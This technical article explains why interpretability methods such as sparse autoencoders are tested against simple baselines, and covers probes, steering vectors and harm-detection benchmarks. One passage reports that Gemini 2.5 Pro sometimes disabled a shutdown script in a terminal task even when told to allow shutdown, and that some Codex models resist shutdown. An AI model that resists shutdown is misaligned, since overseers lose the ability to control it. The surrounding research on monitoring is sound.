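# Testing interpretability methods against simple baselines

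## What the rule asks for and why it is needed

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms those lists layer by layer, and then predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). Anyone who runs the model can print every number, but their meaning isn't obvious. Researchers have built tools meant to translate the numbers into concepts such as "this text is in French" or "the user wants something harmful", and other tools that alter the numbers to change what the model writes.

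It is hard to tell whether an interpretability tool works, because there is rarely a known correct answer to check it against. Researchers have often relied on striking examples or on scores that apply to only one family of tools. A more direct test became prominent in 2025. Researchers try the new tool and the simplest available methods on the same task, and credit the tool only if it does better. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, made this test central to its work after sparse autoencoders, which it had spent much of 2024 on, performed worse than linear probes, a far older and simpler technique.

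### The methods

An activation $x$ is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, $x$ has 2,304 entries. A concept often corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, so activations lie further along that direction when the concept is present. In a 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nanda called this a very valuable heuristic that may not hold universally. The methods below all look for such directions and differ mainly in how they find them.

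A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on labelled activations to detect one concept. The researcher collects activations from texts with the concept and texts without it, then fits weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

comes out near 1 for the first group and near 0 for the second. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

Difference in means skips the fitting. It is the average activation on examples with the concept minus the average on examples without it:

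$$d = \bar{x}_{\text{with}} - \bar{x}_{\text{without}}$$

To use it as a detector, compute $d \cdot x$ for a new text and choose a threshold.

A steering vector is a direction $v$ that the researcher adds to a model's activations while it writes:

$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

The strength $\alpha$ has to be chosen carefully, because the steering has no effect if it is too small and garbles the text if it is too large. A negative $\alpha$ pushes the model away from the concept. The vector $v$ is often just a difference in means, sometimes from a single pair of prompts.

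A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from a different place, because it needs no labels. The idea behind it, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, with only a few active at any moment. An SAE is a second, small network that tries to undo the overlap. Its encoder turns $x$ into a much longer list $z$ made up mostly of zeros, and its decoder rebuilds $x$ from that list:

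$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of $z$ is a latent, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that latent's direction. The function $f$ sets most entries to zero. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1\right]$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error, the second is a charge for switching latents on, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between them. Some designs drop the second term and simply cap the number of active latents. Afterwards a language model usually looks at the texts that activate a latent most strongly and writes a short label for it.

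A latent's value $z_j$ can therefore serve as a detector and its decoder column as a steering vector, so it can be compared directly with the simpler methods. SAEs require far more resources, though. A probe needs a labelled dataset and a regression. According to Nanda, the open SAEs that DeepMind's team released for the Gemma 2 models took about 20 petabytes of storage and roughly as much computing power as training GPT-3.

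### The rule and its parts

Let $s(m)$ be a method's score on some task and $B$ the set of baselines, the simpler or cheaper methods that attempt the same task. The method's uplift is

$$\text{uplift}(m) = s(m) - \max_{b \in B} s(b)$$

and under the rule the method earns credit for the task only if this number is positive.

Suppose a clinic wants to flag chatbot messages from people in a medical emergency. A team trains an SAE, finds a latent labeled "urgent symptoms", and reports an AUROC of 0.95. (AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) A colleague then trains a linear probe on the same activations and gets 0.99. The latent misranks five pairs in a hundred, while the probe misranks one. The uplift is −0.04, so the clinic has no reason to use the SAE. If the best baseline had scored 0.80, the same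 0.95 would have been a valuable result.

The comparison needs a downstream task, meaning one that a person can state and score without mentioning interpretability. For the DeepMind team's March 2025 post *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues looked for a task that was objectively measurable, that other people cared about, and on which SAEs might have an edge. They chose detecting harmful requests. Requiring a downstream task rules out findings stated in the tool's own terms, such as that a latent looks causally important and has a label about test-awareness. An outsider can, however, check whether adding a certain vector makes a model blackmail people more often. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues on the same team, rates this kind of evidence above findings about latents and their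 labels.

Smith and colleagues also asked for a fair comparison with "well-implemented baselines". A probe at a badly chosen layer, or a steering vector tried at only one strength, does not meet that standard. A fair comparison requires equal effort in tuning the new method and the baselines. The inventors of a method have an incentive to tune their own method and neglect the baselines, but a negative result is also worth little if nobody tried hard to make the new method work. When the DeepMind team's SAEs performed disappointingly, the researchers suspected that the SAEs had seen too little chat text, so they trained new versions on chat data before accepting the negative result.

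A fair comparison must also account for the data and access each method gets. If a probe is trained on ten thousand labels and a latent is chosen using fifty, the result mostly reflects the difference in data. Access matters in the same way, since black-box tools use only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box tools also read or change its internals. Researchers sometimes restrict access on purpose. For example, they may forbid investigators to read the outputs directly, to imitate a future in which people cannot judge an AI's answers. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* accepts this condition as legitimate. The restriction must apply to every method, though, or it handicaps only the baselines.

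The test data must be new to all the methods, and preferably out of distribution (OOD), meaning different in kind from the training data. Smith and colleagues would not have been surprised if a probe beat an SAE on familiar examples, because only the probe learns from labels. They trained on some jailbreaks (wordings that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse) and tested on others. They expected this to favour SAEs, reasoning that a classifier restricted to a few meaningful latents would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training set. The practical reason for using new data, Nanda told 80,000 Hours, is that a detector that works only on the jailbreaks in its training data is "basically useless".

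Readers need both the uplift over the baseline and the raw scores, because an uplift of 0.02 means something different over a baseline of 0.60 than over one of 0.97.

The March 2025 post set a softer standard than the win-or-lose rule people often repeat. Ideally SAEs would beat the baseline, but Smith and colleagues would also have counted "even just coming close while being non-trivially different" as a sign that SAEs deserved further refinement. This seems sensible, because two detectors that make different mistakes can work better together than either does alone. Even after a clear loss, researchers can run the same test on later versions. The win-or-lose rule suits someone choosing a tool to use today, but the softer standard is better for deciding what to keep researching.

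### Method minimalism

By December 2025 the team had turned the rule into advice about the order of work, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls "method minimalism". Under this approach, researchers try the simplest methods first, and add complexity or design something new only once those have failed. The methods to start with are prompting, steering, probing, reading the chain of thought (the text a reasoning model writes before it answers), and prefilling, where the researcher writes the opening words of the model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and lets the model continue.

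In the post's worked case, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and had been told that the machine would shut down before it finished them all. The model could disable the shutdown script from the terminal, and sometimes did so even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the chain of thought, which suggested that the instruction to finish the problems conflicted with the instruction to accept the shutdown. When they rewrote the prompt to say that shutdown took precedence, the model complied every time. They ended the investigation there, without using any white-box tools. The explanation may not cover every model. Palisade Research, whose demonstration had prompted the investigation, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resist shutdown even with the clearer prompt.

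Nanda gives other researchers similar advice. In the interview he recommended starting with the "simplest, dumbest technique" and moving to fancier ones if it does not work well enough. The December post suggests spending a few days on prompting, steering and probes before trying anything elaborate, even on a problem chosen because only a special method seemed likely to solve it. It recommends that people who want to invent methods start with a task on which the standard ones have already fallen short, work out why, and then test their refinement against them. It warns that people across machine learning easily get excited about building something complicated and then lose to baselines. A very elaborate method that verifiably wins would still be welcome, and a tool that takes a lot of resources to train may count as low-effort if someone else has already trained it.

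The post also limits where the rule applies. Baselines are crucial when the contribution is a method. When the contribution is an understanding of some phenomenon, comparing techniques matters less, and the main check is whether the explanation makes non-trivial predictions that come true. Jack Lindsey, who leads an interpretability team at Anthropic, accepts objective tasks as a final check but finds them not very helpful during the research and is wary of focusing on them too much. According to the post, Lindsey's team has been unusually successful at open-ended exploration.

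A harder objection is that the rule makes researchers abandon new ideas too early. A technique that does worse than probes this year might beat them in two years. Nanda grants that this could be true but calls it close to unfalsifiable. He thinks a method that will be useful in two years is probably doing something useful already, and finds it "somewhat concerning" if it loses to simple baselines. This is a judgement about how research tends to go, not an experimental result, and the December post concedes that undirected basic science may produce the largest breakthroughs. The stronger argument for the rule is what happens when researchers don't follow it.

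### Why an SAE's own scores are not enough

Before 2025, SAE researchers had plenty of metrics, but it was unclear whether those metrics tracked usefulness. Nobody has a list of the true concepts in a language model to compare with an SAE's dictionary, and Smith and colleagues doubt whether such a list exists. Researchers therefore measured how well an SAE reconstructs activations for a given number of active latents. A perfect reconstruction would mean a great deal, but nobody expects one, and it is unclear how much a smaller error helps. Suppose a model keeps 90% of its performance when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations. Nanda called such a figure "kind of meaningless" because detecting deception might need 99%, or might depend on a handful of latents that the average hardly reflects. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said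 that his team improved these metrics through the first half of 2024 without learning much about whether SAEs were useful. The team learned more by testing SAEs on tasks, where they did well at suggesting unexpected hypotheses but did worse than probes and steering vectors when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted.

Interpretability researchers had already used deliberately meaningless controls to detect misleadingly good results. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) studied heat maps that are supposed to show which pixels drove an image classifier's decision. When they replaced the classifier's trained weights with random ones, some popular methods still produced much the same maps, so those maps could not have been explaining what the classifier had learned. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019)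 gave each word an arbitrary label and trained probes to predict it. A probe that does well at this is memorising, so they proposed judging probes by their accuracy on the real task minus their accuracy on the arbitrary one. This difference is closely related to uplift.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to SAEs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Their first experiment used artificial activations, so the true features were known. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built the activations by adding up about 20 of them at a time. They then trained four SAE designs, each with exactly 3,200 latents and the correct number active. They measured reconstruction by explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE captures.

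When every direction appeared equally often, the TopK SAE design recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions; one found 3 out of 3,200. In a more realistic version, where some directions were common and most were rare, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions, while the others recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. SAEs with the same reconstruction score therefore differed about fivefold in the share of true directions they recovered. The artificial directions switched on independently of one another, unlike real concepts, so these percentages may not carry over to language models.

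For real models the researchers built SAEs with a random part. One version froze the decoder's directions at their random starting values, and another froze the encoder. A third, "soft-frozen" version let each decoder direction move, but only while its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. They compared these with fully trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, using four standard measures. Besides explained variance, these were how well a latent's label predicts which texts activate it, how well the best single latent detects a known concept, and how cleanly swapping latents edits a fact (so that the model places Paris in Japan but still has Parisians speaking French). The headline figures from Korznikov and colleagues are close:

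| Measure | Trained SAE | Random baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | +0.06 |
| Accuracy of latent labels | 0.90 | 0.87 | +0.03 |
| Detecting a concept from latents | 0.72 | 0.69 | +0.03 |
| Editing a fact | 0.72 | 0.73 | −0.01 |

With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance, which helps explain the result in the third row.

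"Random" needs qualifying here, because the closest matches come mostly from the soft-frozen version, whose decoder directions can turn up to about 37 degrees from their random starting points (a cosine of 0.8). Such an SAE can learn a good deal. A soft-frozen direction can reach a cosine of 0.6 with any target perpendicular to its starting point, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. With the decoder fully frozen, explained variance fell to 0.58 and the editing score to between 0.57 and 0.62, although concept detection still tied with the trained SAE at one setting. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the measures, not a verdict on SAEs, and the evidence supports that reading. If a heavily constrained dictionary nearly ties with a trained one on some measure, a good score on that measure is not evidence that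 the trained one is useful.

Methods can also be compared with the model's own neurons, which need no extra training. SAEs became popular partly because Anthropic (2023) judged that a single neuron responds to too many unrelated things to be a natural unit for human understanding. That view has weakened. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), found neurons to be as sparse a basis as SAEs. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in one open model have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.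 Neurons still have to pass the same test as any other tool. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same researchers report that neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

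## Detecting a known concept

Detecting a known concept is the most direct test of the rule, because researchers have labelled examples and can score every method on the same unseen texts. These conditions suit linear probes, so researchers who wanted to give SAEs a fair chance looked for cases where labels are misleading, scarce or sometimes wrong.

### The harmful-intent experiment

Smith and colleagues expected SAEs to do better on unfamiliar data. They assumed that "harmful intent" is a fairly simple combination of a few basic concepts, such as danger, violence and profanity, and that an SAE gives each of these its own latent or small cluster of latents. They thought a dense probe, an ordinary linear probe that can weight every entry of the activation, was more likely to pick up accidental cues.

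The probes had to flag prompts in which the user asks for something harmful, whether or not the model would comply. For training, the team took harmful requests from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The OOD examples came from other collections, including one of innocent prompts that sound toxic. To make the task harder, the team added jailbreaks to harmful prompts and put harmful-looking text inside innocuous requests. Four jailbreaks appeared in training and two others only in the OOD set. The innocuous requests also differed between the two sets. For example, the training set included requests to count the words in the text, and the OOD set included requests to repeat it in capitals. There were 4,046 training, 1,014 validation and 3,850 OOD examples.

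All the probes read layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on the OOD data. The best single latent did much worse and could not fit even the training set. Finetuning the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap. Probes that used several latents did nearly perfectly on familiar data. Smith and colleagues give the number of latents needed for this as about 20 in their summary but as five or more in their detailed results. On the OOD data these probes lost accuracy while the dense probe lost almost none, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

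A further test separated the effect of using few latents from the effect of using an SAE at all. The team trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ instead of the real activation $x$. This lowered AUROC by only 0.002 on validation data, but by 0.048 on OOD data, or 0.039 after finetuning. The SAE had therefore discarded information that mattered much more on OOD data than on validation data.

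Because the baseline scored 0.999, the experiment could show SAEs matching it or doing worse, but no method could have beaten it by more than 0.001.

Smith and colleagues suggest several explanations and guess that a combination of them is responsible. Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few concepts in the model, perhaps because it depends on the values of whoever wrote the labels. They note that this would make the dense probe's success surprising. The model may contain the right concepts, but the SAE may learn them messily or miss some entirely. Or the dictionary may represent accidental cues as well as real ones, in which case restricting a probe to a few latents would not favour the real ones.

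Experiments on artificial data show how much an SAE's own failings can contribute to poor detection. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generated activations from 16,384 known directions in 768 dimensions, with correlations and hierarchies among them like those between "dog" and "animal". Every concept in this data is a direction by construction, so a vague concept can't explain a poor result. Linear probes reached an F1 score of 0.974 (F1 combines missed detections and false alarms, and 1 is perfect), compared with about 0.88 for the latents of the best SAEs.

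### The quiver of arrows

A single task might happen to suit probes. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They worked mainly on Gemma-2-9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. For each SAE probe, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average value differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. The baselines were five standard classifiers trained on the raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

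With so many datasets and several SAE probes, some SAE probe will win somewhere by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore asked whether a practitioner with a set of methods (a "quiver of arrows") gains anything by adding SAE probes to it. The practitioner can't see the test scores and has to choose by validation score. For a set of methods $P$, the choice is

$$m^*(P) = \arg\max_{m \in P}\ \text{AUROC}_{\text{val}}(m)$$

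and the value of adding the SAE probes $S$ to the baselines $B$ is

$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{test}}\big(m^*(B \cup S)\big) - \text{AUROC}_{\text{test}}\big(m^*(B)\big)$$

Considering an extra method can lower test performance if the method's validation score overstates how well it works on new data. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 on validation data and 0.89 on test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.92 and 0.87. A practitioner who chooses by validation score picks the SAE probe and gets a test score 0.02 lower than logistic regression would have given.

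With plentiful, balanced data, this procedure selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. The researchers then tried four harder regimes. When they cut the training set to as few as two examples, or made one class as rare as 5%, adding SAE probes brought no meaningful average gain at any setting. The other two were label noise, with up to half the training labels flipped, and covariate shift, where the test texts came from a different distribution than the training texts. In both, validation data no longer resemble the test data, so the researchers stopped using validation data to choose among probes and compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. Logistic regression did better on average in both regimes.

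In one test of covariate shift, the task was to detect whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". A latent labelled as mentions of living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French translations, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. The researchers also had a language model rank latents by their labels to drop the irrelevant ones. This raised OOD scores by 0.024 and 0.052 on two of three tasks, much less than the shift had lowered them.

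The set-up had small biases both for and against SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues ran everything at layer 20 because the baselines did best there, although an SAE might represent some concepts more cleanly at another layer. But they also chose which SAEs to use partly from test scores, and they broke ties in favour of SAE probes. They compared eight SAE designs published between 2023 and 2024, and the newer ones did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

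### How a weak baseline creates a win

These probes read only the last token of each prompt, but the evidence for a concept may lie anywhere in it. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic had already tried using the whole prompt. They trained classifiers to detect questions about biological weapons, using max-pooling, which takes each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. The SAE classifiers did slightly better than classifiers trained on raw activations on prompts written by a language model, and slightly worse on prompts written by people. On prompts translated into other languages or encoded, the SAE classifiers had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for raw activations.

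Bricken and colleagues max-pooled the raw activations as well as the latents, but max-pooling suits latents better. A latent is zero unless something activates it, so its maximum roughly indicates whether its concept appeared anywhere. A single entry of a raw activation usually doesn't represent a concept in this way, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that max-pooling raw activations works poorly. Bricken and colleagues presented their results as preliminary and suggested that a learned form of pooling might help both kinds of classifier.

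Kantamneni and colleagues built that baseline. Their attention-pooled probe scores a prompt with activations $x_1, x_2, \dots$ as

$$s = \sum_t a_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_u e^{x_u \cdot q}}$$

Here $v$ is an ordinary probe direction and $q$ determines how much weight each token gets. Training fits both. The share of datasets on which SAE probes won depended heavily on whether the baselines had this option:

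| SAE probes could use | Baselines could use | SAE probes won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only | Last token only | 2.2% |
| All tokens | Last token only | 19.6% |
| Last token or all tokens | Last token or all tokens | 8.7% |

The SAE probes won nine times as often in the second row as in the first, but much of that gain came from reading the whole prompt. When the baselines could read it too, the SAE probes lost more than half of those wins. The third figure is still above the first, so max-pooling may help SAE probes a little, but the counts are tiny. Kantamneni and colleagues describe a random sample of 60 datasets, but the percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of wins out of 60. They match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46.

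The researchers nearly drew the wrong conclusion themselves. Kantamneni and Engels first titled an early post on the project *SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!*, but changed the title after an attention-based probe removed most of the SAE probes' advantage.

Other favourable results have a similar weakness. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant et al., 2025) reported that SAE features beat raw activations at classifying text, but its raw baseline used a single token. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, points out that these experiments also differ in their choice of latents and classifier, so pooling alone may not explain the disagreement.

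A baseline can also be weak because of its training settings. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google DeepMind, tested new probe designs on some of the datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues. The researchers' own linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.944 for the published logistic regression. They traced the gap to training settings tuned for attention probes with at least ten times as many parameters, and used the published figure as their baseline. Using their own linear probe instead would have made every new design's improvement look 0.13 larger.

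### Finding flaws in datasets

SAEs were more useful for finding flaws in a dataset. Smith and colleagues found that one of the latents that best separated Alpaca from HarmBench responded to question marks. Alpaca contained questions, whereas all the harmful examples were instructions, so a classifier could score well by checking punctuation. The team removed such formatting differences before the main experiment. This presumably helped the dense probe too, so its near-perfect OOD score may be partly due to a clean-up guided by an SAE. Bricken and colleagues similarly found a latent for academic formatting instructions that spuriously predicted "harmless" in their synthetic data.

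Kantamneni and colleagues found errors in CoLA, a well-known dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent repeatedly flagged sentences that were labelled grammatical, such as "An example of these substances be tobacco." They asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote disagreed with the label for 25% of them. The latent was more accurate than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences. But the two were about equally accurate across all the sentences, so the latent must have been less accurate on the correctly labelled ones.

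In another dataset, the task was to tell ChatGPT's writing from human writing. A latent that responded mainly to punctuation reached an AUROC of 0.82, because the AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space.

A plain probe could expose both flaws. Logistic regression trained on CoLA also flagged ungrammatical sentences that had been labeled grammatical. When the researchers ran the AI-text classifier over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. But they ran these checks after the SAE had shown them what to look for. Smith and colleagues doubt that they would have noticed the question marks using only linear probes. A probe also blends every cue it uses into one direction, so a weaker second cue may stay hidden. An SAE lists cues separately and often has labels ready. SAEs therefore do have an advantage, but it is more a matter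 of convenience than of finding things that probes cannot.

Later work also suggests that SAEs help more with explanation than with accuracy. *SAE-Audit* (2026) predicted the outcomes of clinical trials from a language model's activations. An SAE probe was 7.9 percentage points more accurate than a dense probe on neurons at predicting whether a trial would be completed, but the paper reports only that it was at least as accurate as a probe on a random dictionary. The SAE's advantage was clearer when a language model named the features that each probe used. 25% of the SAE features passed the harder of two tests, compared with 7% of neurons and 4% of random directions.

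### Where SAE probes came out ahead

*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025), from OpenAI, reports more favourable results for SAEs on a version of GPT-4o. The four tasks were detecting harassment, violence, wrong answers to obscure factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. The SAE probes max-pooled the SAE's roughly 512,000 latents and used the 1,000 most informative. They beat probes trained on raw last-token activations on most tasks. The exception was sentiment with few labels, probably because the last token already held most of the signal and pooling added noise.

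The best method overall combined a prompt with a probe. Tillman and Mossing put a question after the text, such as whether it contains violence, and trained a linear probe on the activation at the final token, just before the model would answer. This "prompted probing" needed the fewest labels, and with many labels it performed about as well as the SAE probes. Adding an SAE did not substantially improve it. Asking the model directly was also a strong baseline, but every kind of probe was much better at detecting wrong factual answers.

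The raw baselines explain much of the difference from Kantamneni and colleagues. Tillman and Mossing's raw probes used the last token or max-pooling, not attention pooling, so the comparison resembles the 19.6% row of the table. Their OOD results are also less favourable to SAE probes, which generalised worse than raw last-token probes in two of four tests of transfer from English to other languages or from one format to another. When the baselines include prompted probing, SAE probes give little or no uplift. They remain attractive when a company cannot spare the compute to run the extra prompt on every text that prompted probing requires.

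Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a detector of names, addresses and other personal information in messages to an AI agent run by Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. For privacy reasons, the team trained on synthetic messages, then tested on real ones in English and Japanese. SAE probes found more of the personal information than raw probes did, although raw probes did better on English-only data. The SAE probes also beat attention probes that the team had tuned extensively, so weak pooling cannot explain the result. To explain it, Goodfire suggests that the shift from synthetic to real data was unusually large, that its SAE had a smaller dictionary than most, and that labelling individual tokens differs from judging whole prompts.

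This is the best evidence here for SAE probes, and Rakuten deployed them. But a small language model fine-tuned for the task matched them when a detection had to cover exactly the right words, and beat them when partial coverage counted. If that model is included as a baseline, the probes' uplift is zero or negative. Goodfire's practical argument for the probes is that a company can add a new one to a model it already runs at almost no extra cost.

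Linear probes also need baselines. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compared harm detectors that read activations with the model's own refusals, at the same false alarm rate. Linear probes had a detection rate five or six percentage points lower than the refusals in some settings, and seven or eight points higher in others.

### What sparse probing can test

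Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that the DeepMind experiment did not really test SAEs. Even if an SAE split activations perfectly into understandable concepts, with nothing missing, a probe on a few of its latents might generalise no better than a dense probe. It would do better only if classifiers based on a few sensible concepts tend to generalise better, and Marks thought the arguments for that were somewhat weak. If such classifiers do not generalise better, a negative result should lower our hopes for interpretability on this kind of task, but it is only weak evidence about SAEs in particular.

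Marks also argued that a linear probe is not an interpretability method if it is used only as a classifier and nobody studies its direction. When such a probe wins, ordinary machine learning has outperformed interpretability. Marks would consider a test fairer if people read the latents and chose which ones a classifier may use. The pruning experiment by Kantamneni and colleagues came close to this, but a language model chose the latents, and the gains were small.

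Nanda replied that the probing result was only one reason the team changed direction, alongside failures on other tasks and known defects in SAEs, and that the team disagreed about how much weight the result deserved. But people need to detect harmful intent, so it counts against SAEs if probes can detect it and SAEs can't. A small gap would have been acceptable, but a large one suggested to Nanda that the SAE had failed to find the right concept, either because the model has no such concept or because the SAE was poor.

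Marks is right that a loss for sparse probes does not by itself show that an SAE is bad, but this objection doesn't apply to the reconstruction test, which used a dense probe. A perfect SAE would have reproduced the activations exactly, and the probe would have performed just as well on them, so the 0.048 drop is evidence against the SAEs themselves.

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) later tested a perfect dictionary on artificial data. Activations can hold more concepts than a linear probe can separate. They estimate that if a model has a million concepts and 100 are active at once, a nonlinear method can recover them from about 920 dimensions, while a linear one needs about 20,000. They trained classifiers to detect one concept and tested them on combinations of concepts missing from the training data. If concept A always appears with B in training,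 a classifier can succeed by detecting B, but it then fails when A appears with C instead.

Given the true dictionary $W$, the researchers found the active concepts in each activation $y$ by solving

$$\min_h\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert y - Wh\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert h\rVert_1$$

afresh for every input, instead of using an SAE's fixed encoder. A classifier on the resulting list $h$ was about 97% accurate on the new combinations. With up to 500 concepts, a dictionary learned by the same classical method, called sparse coding, gave 92%, against 83% for linear probes. SAEs showed no consistent advantage over the probes. A perfect dictionary can therefore help after all, at least when the label depends on a single clean concept, which may not be true of harmful intent. Learning the dictionary is the hard part: with thousands of concepts, sparse coding also fell behind linear probes.

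On real activations from Gemma-2-2B, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found much smaller differences. Average accuracy over eight datasets was 95.79% for sparse coding, 95.62% for linear probes and 94.63% for an SAE. The test data resembled the training data, so these results don't show whether sparse coding would keep its OOD advantage in a real model.

Another approach is to train the SAE with labels. *ProbeSAE* (Malandri, Mercorio and Serino, 2026) finetunes an existing SAE with an extra loss term that penalises wrong classifications by a probe on its latents. This narrows the gap between sparse and dense probes, but the SAE needs labelled examples of the concept in advance, as a linear probe does.

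## Steering a model towards a known concept

A direction that detects a concept well may steer badly. Suppose each activation has only two entries. The concept adds 1 to the first entry, while unrelated variation adds the same random amount to both. The best linear probe subtracts the second entry from the first to cancel the unrelated variation, so its direction is (1, −1). The concept moves activations along (1, 0), and difference in means finds this direction because the random amounts average out. Steering with the probe's direction would also lower the second entry, which the concept never changes. Detection results therefore don't show which method steers best, so researchers had to test steering separately.

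### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., ICML 2025) introduced the benchmark that several later studies of SAE steering use. Its concepts come from the published labels of SAE latents, such as "error messages related to system calls and file operations", so an SAE supposedly had a latent for every concept. The benchmark has four tasks of 500 concepts each, one task per layer, for two layers in each of the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B.

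For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 answers that included it. These and 72 ordinary answers made up a training set of 144 examples, which cost less than a cent. The standard SAE method did not use these examples because its latent already had a label.

To test steering, the researchers gave the model ten everyday instructions per concept and tried 14 strengths. They used five instructions to choose the strength and the other five to measure the result. A language model judged whether each answer included the concept ($C$), addressed the instruction ($I$) and read fluently ($F$), giving 0, 1 or 2 for each. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

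$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

The harmonic mean of 2, 2 and 1 is 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. If any of the scores is 0, the overall score is 0, whereas the ordinary average of 2, 2 and 0 is 1.33. A method therefore can't score well just by making the model repeat the concept's name.

The averages over the four tasks were:

| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection (AUROC) |
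|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT finetuning | 0.741 | – |
| Full finetuning (2B model, 20 concepts) | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA finetuning | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labels | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

LoRA trains a small set of extra weights, and LoReFT trains a small edit to the activations. Wu and colleagues' ReFT-r1 learns one direction per concept and trains it both to detect the concept and to steer the model. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote a prompt telling Gemma to include the concept even where it seemed out of place. Prompting had no steering strength to tune, so it received less tuning than the SAEs, but it still outperformed them.

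The SAE's uplift over prompting is −0.729. An answer with no zeros scores at least 1, so the SAE's average of 0.165 means that at least 83% of its steered answers got at least one zero. On the 9B model, prompting averaged 1.07, so more than half of its answers had no zeros. Prompting averaged about 0.71 on the smaller model, while the SAE score was about 0.16 on both.

Bad labels explain part of the SAE's poor results, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. Prompting used the concept's description, and the finetuning methods, difference in means and the probe learned from examples, but the SAE relied on a latent that might not match its label. When the researchers instead picked the latent that best separated the training examples, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, about the same as the 0.914 scored by a classifier that only counts words. Steering did not improve. They also tried Anthropic's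 usual technique, which fixes the latent at a high value instead of adding its direction, and the steering score fell to 0.088.

### Choosing latents that steer

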